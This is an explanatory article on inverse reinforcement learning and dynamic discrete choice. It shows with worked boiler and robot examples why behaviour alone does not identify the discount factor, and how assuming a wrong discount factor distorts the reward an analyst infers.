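# The role of the discount factor in recovering rewards from behaviour

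## What does it mean to recover a reward from behaviour, and where does the discount factor enter?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the task of inferring what an agent values from what it does. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores each situation and action, and an algorithm searches for behaviour with a high total score. IRL instead starts with recorded behaviour and infers the reward function. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) lists some typical cases: a worker choosing between job offers, a shopper redeeming coupons, a physician picking treatments, and a driver in traffic.

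Choices like these have later consequences, so inferring a reward from them also requires a discount factor, γ. This number between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. An agent with γ = 0.9 values a reward of 10 at 9 if it comes one step later and at 8.1 if two steps later. Researchers seldom observe γ. Rawat and Rust (2026) note in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that researchers often treat it as known.

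Economists took up this problem in the 1980s under the name of dynamic discrete choice, and computer scientists came to it independently more than a decade later. Rawat and Rust find that the two groups ended up with much the same mathematics. Economists write utility for reward, conditional choice probability for policy, and usually β for γ. In ordinary reinforcement learning the programmer specifies the reward, while for an economist, as Rawat (2026) puts it in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, utility is a feature of people's preferences that the analyst has to recover from their choices. In IRL, computer scientists also have to recover the reward from behaviour.

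### The model

A householder decides once a year whether to have her boiler serviced. The state s is the boiler's condition this year, reliable or faulty, and the action a is to book the service or skip it. The transition probabilities T(s'|s,a) give the chance of each state next year. In this example, the boiler will be reliable with probability 0.9 after a service and 0.4 without one, whatever its condition now. The reward r(s,a) is higher by u in a reliable year than in a faulty one, and lower by c if she books a service, because of the money and bother involved.

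Her policy π(a|s) is the probability that she takes action a in state s. She cares about the discounted return, which is the sum of this year's reward, γ times next year's, γ² times the following year's, and so on. The cost of a service comes now and the benefit comes next year, so γ directly affects whether a service is worth booking.

### The soft-optimal agent

If the householder were a perfect optimiser, she would choose the better action every time, so an observer would learn which action ranks higher but not by how much. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give the extreme case of a reward that is the same everywhere, which makes every action optimal and so fits any behaviour. Real people also vary their choices from one occasion to the next, which a perfect optimiser has no reason to do.

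For both reasons much of the theory concerns a soft-optimal agent, one that takes each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its long-run value. Two equations describe it:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s'|s,a) V(s'), summing over next states s'

log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Q(s,a) is the long-run value of taking action a in state s, which is the reward now plus γ times the expected value of the next state. The value function V(s) is the discounted reward the agent expects from state s onwards, including an entropy bonus for varying its choices. Since the action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, V(s) must equal the logarithm of the sum of exp Q(s,a) over all actions. This is a softened maximum: it is at least the largest Q in the state and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of actions.

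The equations hold for a noise level λ of 1. In general, the right-hand side of the policy equation is (Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ, so a larger λ makes the choice of action more uniformly random, and as λ approaches zero the agent becomes a strict optimiser again. Setting λ = 1 fixes the unit of reward so that an action whose long-run value is one unit higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen.

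Economists derive the same behaviour from a different assumption. Their agent always picks the best action, but its choice depends partly on private shocks that the observer cannot see, such as a bad mood or an unusually low quote from the plumber. Kang proves that if these shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve) with unit scale and mean zero, the agent has exactly the same Q and the same policy as the soft-optimal agent with λ = 1. An observer therefore could not tell the two accounts apart from a record of states and actions, however long. The accounts do differ as psychology, and Rawat and Rust, who write as economists, prefer unobserved shocks because they see no clear reason why a person should value randomness for its own sake. This disagreement does not affect the role of γ, and a theorem from either field about which rewards fit which choices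 also applies in the other.

### What the choices reveal

An observer with a long enough record can estimate the policy π and the transition probabilities T by counting. As Cao and colleagues explain, the fraction of visits to state s in which the agent takes action a converges to π(a|s), and the fraction of those cases in which s' comes next converges to T(s'|s,a). The record does not include the reward, the value function or γ.

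To see what the counts pin down, write the policy equation for two actions a and b in the same state and subtract. V(s) drops out:

log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = [r(s,a) − r(s,b)] + γ × [expected V after a − expected V after b]

We can measure the left side, but this gives us only the sum of the difference in immediate reward and the discounted difference in future prospects, not the size of each. An agent that often chooses an unpleasant action may dislike it mildly and expect a modest benefit later, or dislike it strongly and expect a large one.

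The boiler gives this numbers. Next year's chances depend only on whether she books the service, so the value of starting a year with a reliable boiler exceeds the value of starting with a faulty one by exactly u. A service raises the chance of a reliable year from 0.4 to 0.9, a gain of 0.5. Her log-odds of booking are therefore

0.5 γ u − c

in either state. Suppose she books in three years out of four, which makes the log-odds log 3, or about 1.1. Suppose also that the observer knows the cost from elsewhere, say c = 2. Then 0.5 γ u must be about 3.1. If γ is 0.9, a reliable year is worth 6.9 to her. If γ is 0.99 it is worth 6.3, and if γ is 0.5 it is worth 12.4. All three householders book in three years out of four, and another century of records would only sharpen the estimate of three quarters. To split the total into its parts the observer has to bring in γ from somewhere else. (Here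 the observer also had to bring in c; without some such outside knowledge, many rewards fit the same behaviour even when γ is known.)

### What the discount factor stands for

The equations contain a single number, but at least three different facts about an agent can lie behind it.

The householder may prefer comfort now to comfort later. Economists call this time preference and usually interpret γ this way. A discount factor of γ corresponds to an interest rate of (1 − γ)/γ per step, so if each step is a year, a γ of 0.9 corresponds to about 11 per cent a year.

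She may instead be perfectly patient but unsure whether she will still live in the house. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, explain that if the process ends with probability 1 − γ at every step, whatever the agent does, then a reward t steps ahead arrives with probability γ to the power t, and the expected undiscounted total equals the discounted return. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives the example of a process with hourly steps and a 70 per cent chance of lasting 20 years. The chance of ending in any given hour is then about two in a million, which makes γ roughly 0.999998. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that when the risk of ending depends on the state or the action, as it would if a neglected boiler could burn the house down, a constant γ does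 not represent it correctly.

Finally, she may just not think very far ahead, even if she neither prefers the present nor expects to move. Many artificial agents similarly discount for computational reasons. When a task has no discounting of its own, Dewanto and Gallagher describe γ as an artificial part of the solution method. Programmers add it to keep an infinite sum finite and to make the calculation converge. In Dewanto and Gallagher's experiments, a higher γ slowed learning, while a lower one produced policies with lower long-run average reward. It would therefore be a mistake to read such an agent's γ as a preference for early rewards.

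These readings can also combine. A householder who discounts by 0.95 a year out of impatience, and has a 0.95 chance each year of staying in the house, behaves as though γ were about 0.90. Someone who is certain to stay and has a γ of 0.90 from impatience alone would make the same choices. A guaranteed long lease would raise the first householder's γ to 0.95 but leave the second's at 0.90, so they would no longer behave alike. The reading matters just as much to anyone who wants to help, because a preference for early comfort is arguably something to respect, while a failure to look ahead may be something she would like help with.

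(A constant γ is itself a simplification. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) notes that it does not match the preferences that experimenters have measured in humans and animals.)

The weights 1, γ, γ², … sum to 1/(1 − γ), so the agent gives the whole future the same total weight that an agent without discounting would give to 1/(1 − γ) steps. This is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. If discounting represents a chance that the process ends at each step, 1/(1 − γ) is also the expected lifetime of the process, and *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) takes the effective horizon to be of that order.

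| γ | Approximate horizon, 1/(1 − γ) | Weight on a reward 10 steps ahead | Steps that hold 95% of all the weight | Equivalent interest rate per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 0.001 | 5 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.35 | 29 | 11% |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.90 | 299 | 1% |

The conversion is rough, since with γ = 0.9 about a third of the total weight still lies beyond the tenth step. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon more strictly, as the number of steps that contains all but a chosen fraction ε of the weight. The fourth column uses this definition with ε at 5 per cent. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the horizon about ten times longer on either measure.

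A value of γ also can't be interpreted without knowing the length of a time step. A γ of 0.9 per year is equivalent to about 0.991 per month, and the horizon is roughly ten years in both cases. An analyst who switched from yearly to monthly data but kept γ at 0.9 would shorten the agent's assumed horizon to ten months.

### Why anyone wants the reward

The policy is easier to estimate than the reward, and it is all a forecaster needs as long as circumstances stay the same. But suppose the boiler firm moves its visits from the end of the year to the beginning, so that a service improves this year's odds and leaves next year's alone. Her log-odds of booking become 0.5 u − c, with no discounting. Someone who had only copied her habits would still predict that she books in three years out of four. An observer who had settled on γ = 0.9, and so on u = 6.9, would predict 81 per cent, while one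 who had settled on γ = 0.5 and u = 12.4 would predict over 98 per cent. The two estimates fitted the old record equally well, but they now give different predictions. They also lead to different decisions about how to help her. If a landlord could spend 8 units on her behalf to turn a faulty year into a reliable one, it would be worth doing if u = 12.4 but not if u = 6.9.

Economists call this general point the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when the conditions they face change, so regularities estimated under an old policy are a poor guide to a new one. Cao and colleagues cite it as the reason to recover the specific reward an agent faces, although any reward that reproduces the agent's policy would be enough for imitation. Rawat and Rust illustrate it with Danish car taxes. Denmark has long taxed new cars at some of the highest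 rates in the world, and those rates have varied so little that it was hard to predict the effect of a cut from past data. Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated drivers' preferences for cars under the existing tax and used them to compute how drivers would behave under other taxes. They concluded that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions.

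Machine learning researchers call the same concern transfer. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which Fu and colleagues disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot after training. A controller trained to match expert behaviour failed completely, while an agent that retrained on a reward inferred from the demonstrations learned a new crawling gait.

There is also some evidence from people. Rawat and Rust cite work by Todd and Wolpin, who estimated preferences from the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment group would change its behaviour. Such successes depend on correctly separating preferences from surroundings. Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car whose designers infer its reward from city traffic. If the designers confuse what drivers want with how city traffic moves, the car may do well in town and fail on a country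 road.

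## Which rewards fit the same behaviour when the discount factor is known, and which when it is not?

In the boiler example, the observer had to be told the cost of a service, c, and the discount factor, γ, because the record contains neither. If the observer is told only γ, the record narrows down the possible rewards but still leaves more than one.

### When the discount factor is known

For a soft-optimal agent, Cao and colleagues describe exactly which rewards remain. Their Theorem 1 takes a policy π that gives every action some positive probability, a discount factor γ below 1, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. Exactly one reward then gives the agent v as its value function and π as its policy:

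r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) v(s')

The formula is just the policy equation rearranged. The surprising part is that v can be anything at all. If we make up a function v and compute r from it, we might expect an agent with that reward to have some other value function, and so to behave differently. Cao and colleagues prove that this can't happen. Let g(s) be the agent's actual value function minus v, divided by λ. Substituting r into the equation for the value function gives

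exp g(s) = Σ π(a|s) exp(γ × expected g after a), summing over actions

The right side is an average, so it is at most exp(γ × the largest g). In the state where g is largest, this means the largest g is at most γ times itself. Since γ is below 1, the largest g can't be positive. By the same argument, the smallest g can't be negative. So g is zero in every state, and the made-up v is the value function.

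From here on λ = 1. In the boiler example v consists of two numbers, one for a reliable boiler and one for a faulty one, and their difference is u, the extra reward in a reliable year. The householder books in three years out of four whatever the boiler's condition. Putting this into the formula gives a service cost of

c = 0.5 γ u − 1.1

An observer who knows that γ = 0.9 therefore has a line of candidate pairs. One is u = 6.9 and c = 2. Another is u = 20 and c = 7.9, which describes someone who hates both cold showers and the plumber's visits. A third is u = 0 and c = −1.1, which describes someone who doesn't mind a faulty boiler but enjoys the plumber's visits.

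Cao and colleagues also count how many numbers in the reward the policy leaves free. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of n × k numbers. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. This leaves n free numbers, one for each state. The boiler example has four rewards and two independent probabilities, which leaves two free numbers: u, and a constant that we can add to all four rewards.

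The terms in v were known before this theorem. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell studied how a programmer can give a learning agent extra rewards, as hints, without changing which behaviour is best. They proved that adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s' is safe for any function Φ of the state. Φ is called a potential, and the method is called potential shaping. An agent that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on collects an extra γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) on the first step and γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁) on the second. It discounts the second by γ, so the two terms in Φ(s₁) cancel. Later terms cancel in the same way, leaving only −Φ(s₀), which the agent can't affect because it can't change the state it started in. Setting Φ = −v and averaging over next states gives exactly the terms in Theorem 1.

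Shaping therefore leaves the policy unchanged. For a soft-optimal agent, it is the only change to the reward that does so when γ and the transition probabilities are fixed. Kang credits this result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, and to Cao and colleagues.

The cancellation depends on using the agent's own γ. If the programmer shapes with γ but the agent discounts by γ', the hints add up to

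−Φ(s₀) + (γ − γ') × [Φ(s₁) + γ'Φ(s₂) + γ'²Φ(s₃) + …]

The agent can influence which states it visits later, so the hints now give it a reason to change its behaviour.

For some purposes it doesn't matter which candidate is the true reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that the difference in value between any two policies is the same for every reward in the set, as long as γ and the transition probabilities stay the same. Shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount in a given starting state, so it can't change their ranking. Any reward in the set can therefore be used to compare plans for the same boiler, firm and householder. The choice does matter for predictions about a new environment or a new discount factor, and for finding out what the householder actually prefers, such as whether she likes plumbers.

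### Agents that always choose the best action

Since a strictly optimal agent reveals only which action ranks higher, its choices give inequalities instead of equations. Ng and Russell derived these inequalities in 2000 for state-only rewards, which depend on the state and not on the action taken there. Write r for the list of rewards, T* for the matrix of transition probabilities under the agent's own choices, and T_a for the matrix under some other action a. The agent's value function is r + γT*r + γ²T*²r + …, which equals (I − γT*)⁻¹r, where I is the identity matrix. The observed policy is optimal if and only if, for every state and every alternative action a,

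(T* − T_a)(I − γT*)⁻¹ r ≥ 0

In words, the expected value of the next state must be at least as high after the chosen action as after any other.

Many rewards pass this test besides the constant one. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), following Ng and Russell, gives two further reasons why behaviour may not identify the reward. Multiplying a reward by a positive number leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged, and the same behaviour may also be optimal under two rewards that differ by more than scale. A soft-optimal agent is more informative, because it would choose uniformly at random under a constant reward and more decisively under a larger multiple of a non-constant one. Ng and Russell chose the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from its alternatives, but this does not guarantee that it is the true reward.

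The inequalities can constrain γ very little, as a small example shows. A household robot is always in one of two rooms. At each step it either stays or moves to the other room, both actions always succeed, and its reward depends only on which room it is in. Suppose it always stays when it is in room 1 and always moves when it is in room 2. Whichever room it starts in, it will be in room 1 from the next step onwards, so the values of the two rooms differ only by this step's reward. The inequalities therefore reduce to r(1) ≥ r(2), which does not involve γ. The behaviour is consistent with a robot that is nearly myopic or extremely patient, whether the reward in room 1 is slightly or vastly higher.

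In larger problems γ does affect the inequalities, but the policy can still stay the same over a wide range. A finite model has only finitely many ways to assign one action to each state, so as γ rises smoothly the best policy either stays the same or changes abruptly. For example, a householder with u = 6.9 and c = 2 who never makes a mistake books whenever 0.5γu exceeds c, or when γ is above 0.58. She would book every year whether γ was 0.6 or 0.99. A soft-optimal householder with the same reward would book in 52 per cent of years with a γ of 0.6 and in 80 per cent with a γ of 0.99. Because her behaviour responds smoothly to γ, an observer could work out γ from it if they already knew the reward.

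### When the discount factor is unknown

Each value of γ has its own set of rewards that fit the behaviour, so an observer who doesn't know γ has to keep the union of these sets. In the boiler example, each set is a line, c = 0.5γu − 1.1. The lines all pass through the point u = 0, c = −1.1 and get steeper as γ rises, so they sweep out a wedge as γ runs from 0 up to 1.

The wedge excludes some rewards. If a service costs the householder 2, a reliable year must be worth more than about 6.2 to her however patient she is, or she would not book so often. But the observer has one more free number than before. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2025) does the same count for the economists' model. With J states and K actions, it finds 2JK equations in 2JK + J + 1 unknowns, so an analyst needs at least J + 1 further restrictions.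 J of these correspond to the free value function, and the last to the discount factor.

Not knowing γ adds only one unknown number to a model that may have hundreds of states, but it causes a different kind of problem. Rewards on the same line are shaped versions of each other, so they all give the same behaviour in a householder with the corresponding γ, whereas rewards on different lines are not shaped versions of each other, except where the lines cross, and can recommend different actions. Suppose an adviser assumes γ = 0.9 and infers u = 6.9 and c = 2, then learns that the householder's γ is really 0.5 and plans for her with the new γ but the old reward. A soft-optimal householder with that reward and γ = 0.5 would book in only 43 per cent of years, and the best plan without noise would be never to book. She actually books in three years out of four. So when γ is unknown, the choice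 between candidate rewards matters even to someone who only wants to rank plans in the same environment.

The point where the lines cross deserves a closer look. If we set v = 0 in Theorem 1, every term containing γ disappears and the reward is

r(s,a) = log π(a|s)

This reward always fits, and it fits under every discount factor, including γ = 0. It gives the householder −0.29 for booking and −1.39 for skipping, and nothing for the state of the boiler. It describes an agent that simply likes what it does, with its liking for each action read off from how often it takes it. Since its value function is zero everywhere, it doesn't care where it ends up. It would go on behaving in the same way if the transition probabilities changed. (With γ = 0 exactly, we can also add any function of the state, because a fully myopic agent takes no account of where its actions lead.)

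A reward like this explains nothing, but this cannot be detected from how well it fits. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that, in tasks with a fixed number of steps, fitting a reward of this form by a standard IRL method is equivalent to imitation, meaning fitting the policy directly by maximum likelihood. Cao and colleagues find a related problem in many existing methods. Some maximum-entropy IRL algorithms treat the probability of a whole sequence of states and actions as proportional to the exponential of its total reward, times the transition probabilities. They say this tacitly assumes that the agent is myopic.

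Usually, no other reward fits under two different discount factors. The proof assumes the rank condition, which is that only constant functions of the state have the same expected next value under every action. This means that the agent's actions make enough difference to where it goes next. The boiler example satisfies the condition. A service raises the chance of a reliable year by 0.5, so a function with the same expected value after booking and after skipping must take the same value for a reliable boiler as for a faulty one.

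Now suppose that one reward fits under both γ and γ', with value functions v and w. Theorem 1 gives two formulas for this reward, and the terms in log π cancel when we set them equal. Rearranging what is left gives, for every state s and action a,

v(s) − w(s) = expected value of [γv(s') − γ'w(s')] after taking a in s

The left side doesn't depend on the action, so the right side can't either. By the rank condition, γv − γ'w must then be some constant, k. The expected value of a constant is the constant itself, so v − w = k as well. Substituting v = w + k into γv − γ'w = k gives

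(γ − γ') w = (1 − γ) k

Since γ and γ' differ, w is constant, and therefore so is v. A constant v only adds a constant to log π. So the sets for two different discount factors share only rewards of the form log π plus a constant.

An observer who assumes the wrong γ rules out the true reward before looking at any data, unless the agent's true value function is constant. Choosing more carefully among the remaining candidates, for example by preferring simple rewards, can't recover the true one. How far the nearest candidate is from the true reward is a separate question. The same rank condition determines whether a reward can be recovered from two agents who share it but discount differently. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that this condition is equivalent to the one for recovering a state-only reward from a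 single agent.

The rank condition can fail. For example, if the state includes the weather, a function of tomorrow's weather has the same expected value whether or not the householder books a service. A more extreme case is a commuter who is at home and at the office on alternate steps, and chooses only between the car and the train. Her choices don't affect where she will be next, so we cannot infer from them how much she likes either place. In her case, the same set of rewards fits the behaviour for every discount factor, so assuming the wrong γ does no harm.

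### The same result in economics

Economists had shown earlier that choice data alone do not determine the discount factor in a dynamic discrete choice model. Rust proved this in 1994, and Magnac and Thesmar gave a sharper version in 2002. Abbring and Daljord (2018) restate the result in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. For any discount factor from 0 up to but not including 1, some utility function reproduces the observed choices exactly, and the usual normalisation makes it unique.

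The result holds even when the analyst knows a great deal. Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan (2021), in *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*, assume that the analyst observes everything relevant about the situation except the agent's private shocks. These shocks add to the reward, the analyst knows their distribution, and they have no effect on the next state given the current state and action. Under these assumptions, the model explains the data equally well with any discount factor between 0 and 1. Aguirregabiria and colleagues explain that the difference in future prospects between two actions depends on the same variables as the difference in immediate reward. So whenever we change the discount factor, we can change the immediate reward in each state to compensate.

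Abbring and Daljord also conclude from Magnac and Thesmar's result that, without extra restrictions, no record of states and choices could refute the model. Every other γ would fit the data just as closely, so a close fit is no evidence for the assumed γ.

Hao and colleagues report that most empirical studies fix the discount factor somewhere between 0.9 and 0.99, and that studies which estimate it, using extra assumptions, often find lower values. If those estimates are roughly right, some of the fixed values must be wrong, although discount factors do seem to differ between settings.

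### Restrictions that identify the reward only for a given γ

Researchers usually add a restriction to single out one reward from the full set of candidates. Two common restrictions do this well when γ is known, but when γ is unknown, each leaves a curve of rewards, with one reward for each value of γ.

One restriction is that the reward is state-only. It suits a robot that should be in the right place, or a game with points for reaching certain squares. If the reward doesn't depend on the action, it drops out of the earlier comparison between two actions a and b, which leaves

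log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = γ × [expected v after a − expected v after b]

Cao and colleagues prove in their Theorem 5 that a state-only reward can explain the policy if and only if some function v satisfies all these equations. Many policies fail this requirement. If a solution exists and γ is known, the reward is identified up to a constant exactly when the rank condition holds. Any two rewards that fit then differ by the same number in every state.

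But γ and v appear in these equations only as a product. If v solves them for γ, then γv/γ' solves them for γ'. Putting this new value function into Theorem 1 gives the state-only reward that fits under γ':

r(s) = log π(a|s) + (γ/γ') v(s) − γ × [expected v after a]

Only the middle term changes with γ'. Every positive discount factor therefore has its own state-only reward that reproduces the same behaviour. A discount factor of 0 fits only if the agent chooses actions uniformly at random, because an agent that cares only about its present state has no reason to prefer one action to another.

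Testing the state-only restriction cannot reveal γ. Some policies fail the test, but if the equations have a solution for one positive γ, they have one for every positive γ, so a given policy gets the same result for every positive γ. Counting equations is also misleading here, because with three or more actions the restriction supplies more than the J + 1 restrictions that Hao and colleagues ask for, yet it still gives no information about γ.

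The robot with two rooms shows this in numbers. Suppose it is now soft-optimal. From either room it can reach the same two rooms next, so the difference in value between the rooms is again just the difference in reward. Its log-odds of staying in room 1 are therefore

γ × [r(1) − r(2)]

and its log-odds of staying in room 2 are the negative of this. Suppose it stays in room 1 on 73 per cent of occasions, which makes the log-odds 1. Then the reward gap between the rooms is 10 if γ is 0.1, 2 if γ is 0.5 and 1.11 if γ is 0.9.

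The other common restriction is an anchor action, whose reward the analyst fixes in advance in every state, usually at zero. Economists often choose doing nothing, or keeping the status quo. In Rust's well-known model of a manager who decides when to replace bus engines, Kang takes replacement as the anchor, with a payoff that the analyst specifies instead of estimating. Setting the reward of the anchor action to zero in Theorem 1 gives

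V(s) = −log π(anchor|s) + γ × [expected V after the anchor action]

This is a system of linear equations, one for each state, and Kang proves that it has exactly one solution for any given γ. We can read V(s) as the discounted total of −log π(anchor|s) along the path the agent would follow if it always took the anchor action. Once we have V, Theorem 1 gives the reward of every other action. This calculation requires a value for γ, and a different γ generally gives a different V and different rewards.

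Suppose the robot's anchor action is moving, with a reward of zero in both rooms. Solving the two equations then gives staying a reward of 1/(1 + γ) in room 1 and −1/(1 + γ) in room 2. The table compares the two restrictions. Every reward in it produces the same behaviour under the γ in its row.

| γ | Reward gap between the rooms, if the reward is state-only | Reward for staying in room 1, if moving is worth 0 |
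|---|---|---|
| 0 | none fits | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.50 |

The state-only column varies much more. A state-only reward can influence the robot's choice only through later states, so when γ is small, the reward has to be very large to have any effect. With an anchor, the reward can also affect the choice directly, so it never has to exceed 1.

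Kang calls the anchor assumption a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it doesn't rule out any behaviour. Aguirregabiria and colleagues warn that it is not innocuous in a dynamic model, because the way an agent responds to new transition probabilities or a new discount factor depends on the level of the reward that the analyst set to zero. The boiler example suggests that both are right. Suppose an observer assumes that skipping a service is worth zero whatever the boiler's condition. Because the householder books equally often in both states, the equations make V constant and booking worth 1.1 for every value of γ, which is the point where all the lines cross. But if she really has γ = 0.9, u = 6.9 and c = 2, this answer is badly wrong. Skipping a service in a reliable year is then worth 6.9 more to her than skipping one in a faulty year, so the anchor was false, and the observer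 has wrongly concluded that she enjoys the plumber's visits. If the firm moved its visits to the start of the year, the observer would expect no change in her bookings, but they would rise from 75 to 81 per cent.

This problem also arises in applied work. Hao and colleagues cite Aguirregabiria and Suzuki, who studied when firms enter and leave a market. Analysts who see only a firm's choices cannot tell apart its fixed costs, its entry cost and its scrap value on leaving, so they often set the scrap value to zero. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki showed that this assumption can change predictions about policy.

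Anchors are a special case of a wider family of normalisations. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* covers any rule that fixes a weighted average of the rewards in each state. For example, a rule might require the rewards in each state to sum to zero, or their average under standard medical care to match historical outcomes. For a given γ, each such rule determines exactly one reward, again through a linear equation that contains γ. By Hao and colleagues' count, such a rule supplies J restrictions, one for each state, but an analyst needs J + 1. The missing restriction must concern γ. The analyst can assume a value for γ or look for an exclusion restriction, a variable that changes the agent's future prospects but not its current reward.

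## How does a wrong discount factor distort the inferred reward?

When the rank condition holds, an analyst who considers only rewards that depend on the state alone finds one for each positive discount factor, and all of them fit the behaviour equally well. If the assumed discount factor is wrong, the inferred reward is wrong too, but the error has a simple form, so we can predict which states the analyst will overrate.

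### The error in a state-only reward

Suppose an agent really has a state-only reward r and a discount factor γ, and an analyst assumes γ' instead. The size of the error follows from Theorem 5 of Cao and colleagues, which led to the earlier formula for the state-only reward that fits under γ'. With V as the agent's true value function, the analyst infers

r'(s) = log π(a|s) + (γ/γ') V(s) − γ × [expected V after a]

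The true reward is the same expression with V(s) as its middle term, so subtracting it leaves

r'(s) − r(s) = (γ/γ' − 1) V(s)

up to a constant. The analyst reports the true reward plus a multiple of the agent's value function.

V(s) is high in states the agent likes, but also in states that merely lead to something it likes, such as a dentist's waiting room for someone with toothache. If the analyst assumes too little patience, γ' is below γ and the multiplier is positive, so the inferred reward for the waiting room includes some of the value of the relief that follows. The analyst sees the patient go to some trouble to reach the waiting room, believes that he cares little about what happens later, and concludes that he likes waiting rooms. If the analyst assumes too much patience, the multiplier is negative and the inferred reward for the waiting room is too low. The analyst expects someone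 that patient to be even keener to get there, and so concludes that he dislikes something about the room.

The two mistakes differ in how bad they can get. Since γ' is below 1, the multiplier can't fall as low as γ − 1, but it grows without limit as γ' approaches 0. For an agent with γ = 0.9:

| Assumed γ' | Multiple of V added to the true reward |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | +8 |
| 0.45 | +1 |
| 0.8 | +0.125 |
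| 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.95 | −0.053 |
| 0.99 | −0.091 |

For this agent, a γ' that is too low can distort the reward far more than one that is too high. A high γ' is not always safe, though, because the multiplier's lower limit depends on the agent's γ. If the agent's γ is 0.2 and the analyst assumes 0.99, the multiplier is −0.80, which subtracts four fifths of V.

The formula also covers some cases in which no state-only reward fits exactly. For these, Cao and colleagues suggest choosing the value function that comes closest to satisfying the equations, in the least-squares sense, and computing from it a reward that depends on the action as little as possible. The equations contain only the product of the discount factor and the value function, so assuming γ' instead of γ rescales the value function and shifts the reward by the same multiple of the value function as before.

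### Three rooms

A robot moves between an idle room, a corridor and a goal room. From the idle room it can stay or go to the corridor. From the corridor it can go to the idle room or the goal room, and from the goal room it can go to the corridor or the idle room. Every move succeeds. The robot is soft-optimal with γ = 0.9, and its values are 0 in the idle room, 3 in the corridor and 8 in the goal room.

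These values determine the reward. In each room, V is the reward plus the softened maximum of γV over the two rooms the robot can reach next, so

idle: r = 0 − log(exp 2.7 + exp 0) = −2.77

corridor: r = 3 − log(exp 7.2 + exp 0) = −4.20

goal: r = 8 − log(exp 2.7 + exp 0) = 5.23

Only differences in reward matter, so we can set the idle room's reward to 0. The corridor's reward is then −1.44 and the goal's is 8. The robot walks through the corridor, despite its negative reward, to reach the goal. It moves from the idle room to the corridor 94 per cent of the time, and from the corridor it almost always goes on to the goal.

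The next table gives the rewards that an analyst would infer from a perfect record of this behaviour.

| Room | V | True reward (γ = 0.9) | Inferred with γ' = 0.45 | Inferred with γ' = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corridor | 3 | −1.44 | +1.56 | −1.71 |
| Goal | 8 | 8 | 16 | 7.27 |

With γ' = 0.45 the multiplier is 1, so the analyst adds all of V. This doubles the goal's reward and changes the corridor's reward from negative to positive. With γ' = 0.99 the analyst subtracts about an eleventh of V, and both inferred rewards stay close to their true values.

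While the building stays as it is, the wrong sign does no harm, because going back and forth between the corridor and the goal is the best policy under all three rewards. If the owner bricks up the goal room, the corridor leads only back to the idle room and the robot has no reason to enter it. It then does so from the idle room only 19 per cent of the time, because of its noise. An analyst who had assumed a discount factor of 0.45 would predict 58 per cent, and one who had assumed 0.99 would predict 14 per cent.

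The consequences are worse if someone builds a machine to pursue the inferred reward. A machine that maximised the reward from the 0.45 column would walk in and out of the corridor forever, because each visit yields a gain of 1.56 under that reward. Each visit is a loss of 1.44 by the robot's real preferences, so the best plan is to stay put.

### When a small error in γ matters

The inferred reward changes smoothly with the assumed discount factor γ'. If the analyst had assumed 0.89 for the robot, the inferred reward would be −1.40 for the corridor and 8.09 for the goal, which is close enough for most purposes. The same error of 0.01 can matter much more for more patient agents, because their values can differ by far more than their rewards do.

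We can put a limit on this. Suppose every state offers the same number of actions. No state can then be worth more than receiving the highest reward forever, or less than receiving the lowest reward forever, apart from an entropy term that is the same in both cases. So the values of two states differ by at most the range of the reward divided by 1 − γ. Combining this with the error formula, the analyst misjudges the difference in reward between any two states by at most

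|γ − γ'| / (γ'(1 − γ)) × the range of the reward

If an agent's true discount factor is γ = 0.9 and the analyst assumes γ' = 0.89, the error in the inferred reward can be at most 11 per cent of the reward's range. The limit rises to 102 per cent for γ = 0.99 and γ' = 0.98, and to about nine times the range for γ = 0.999 and γ' = 0.99. In most problems the error is well below the limit, but it comes close when the agent enters a state that is hard to leave. For example, one day of an illness that lasts for decades may be only mildly unpleasant, while avoiding the illness altogether is worth a great deal. An analyst who assumes the patient is even slightly less patient than they are may conclude that each day of the illness is far worse than it is.

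### When the analyst has no restriction

All of this assumes the analyst uses a restriction that leaves only one reward for each discount factor. Without that restriction, every potential function gives another reward that fits the behaviour, and the size of the error depends on which reward the analyst picks.

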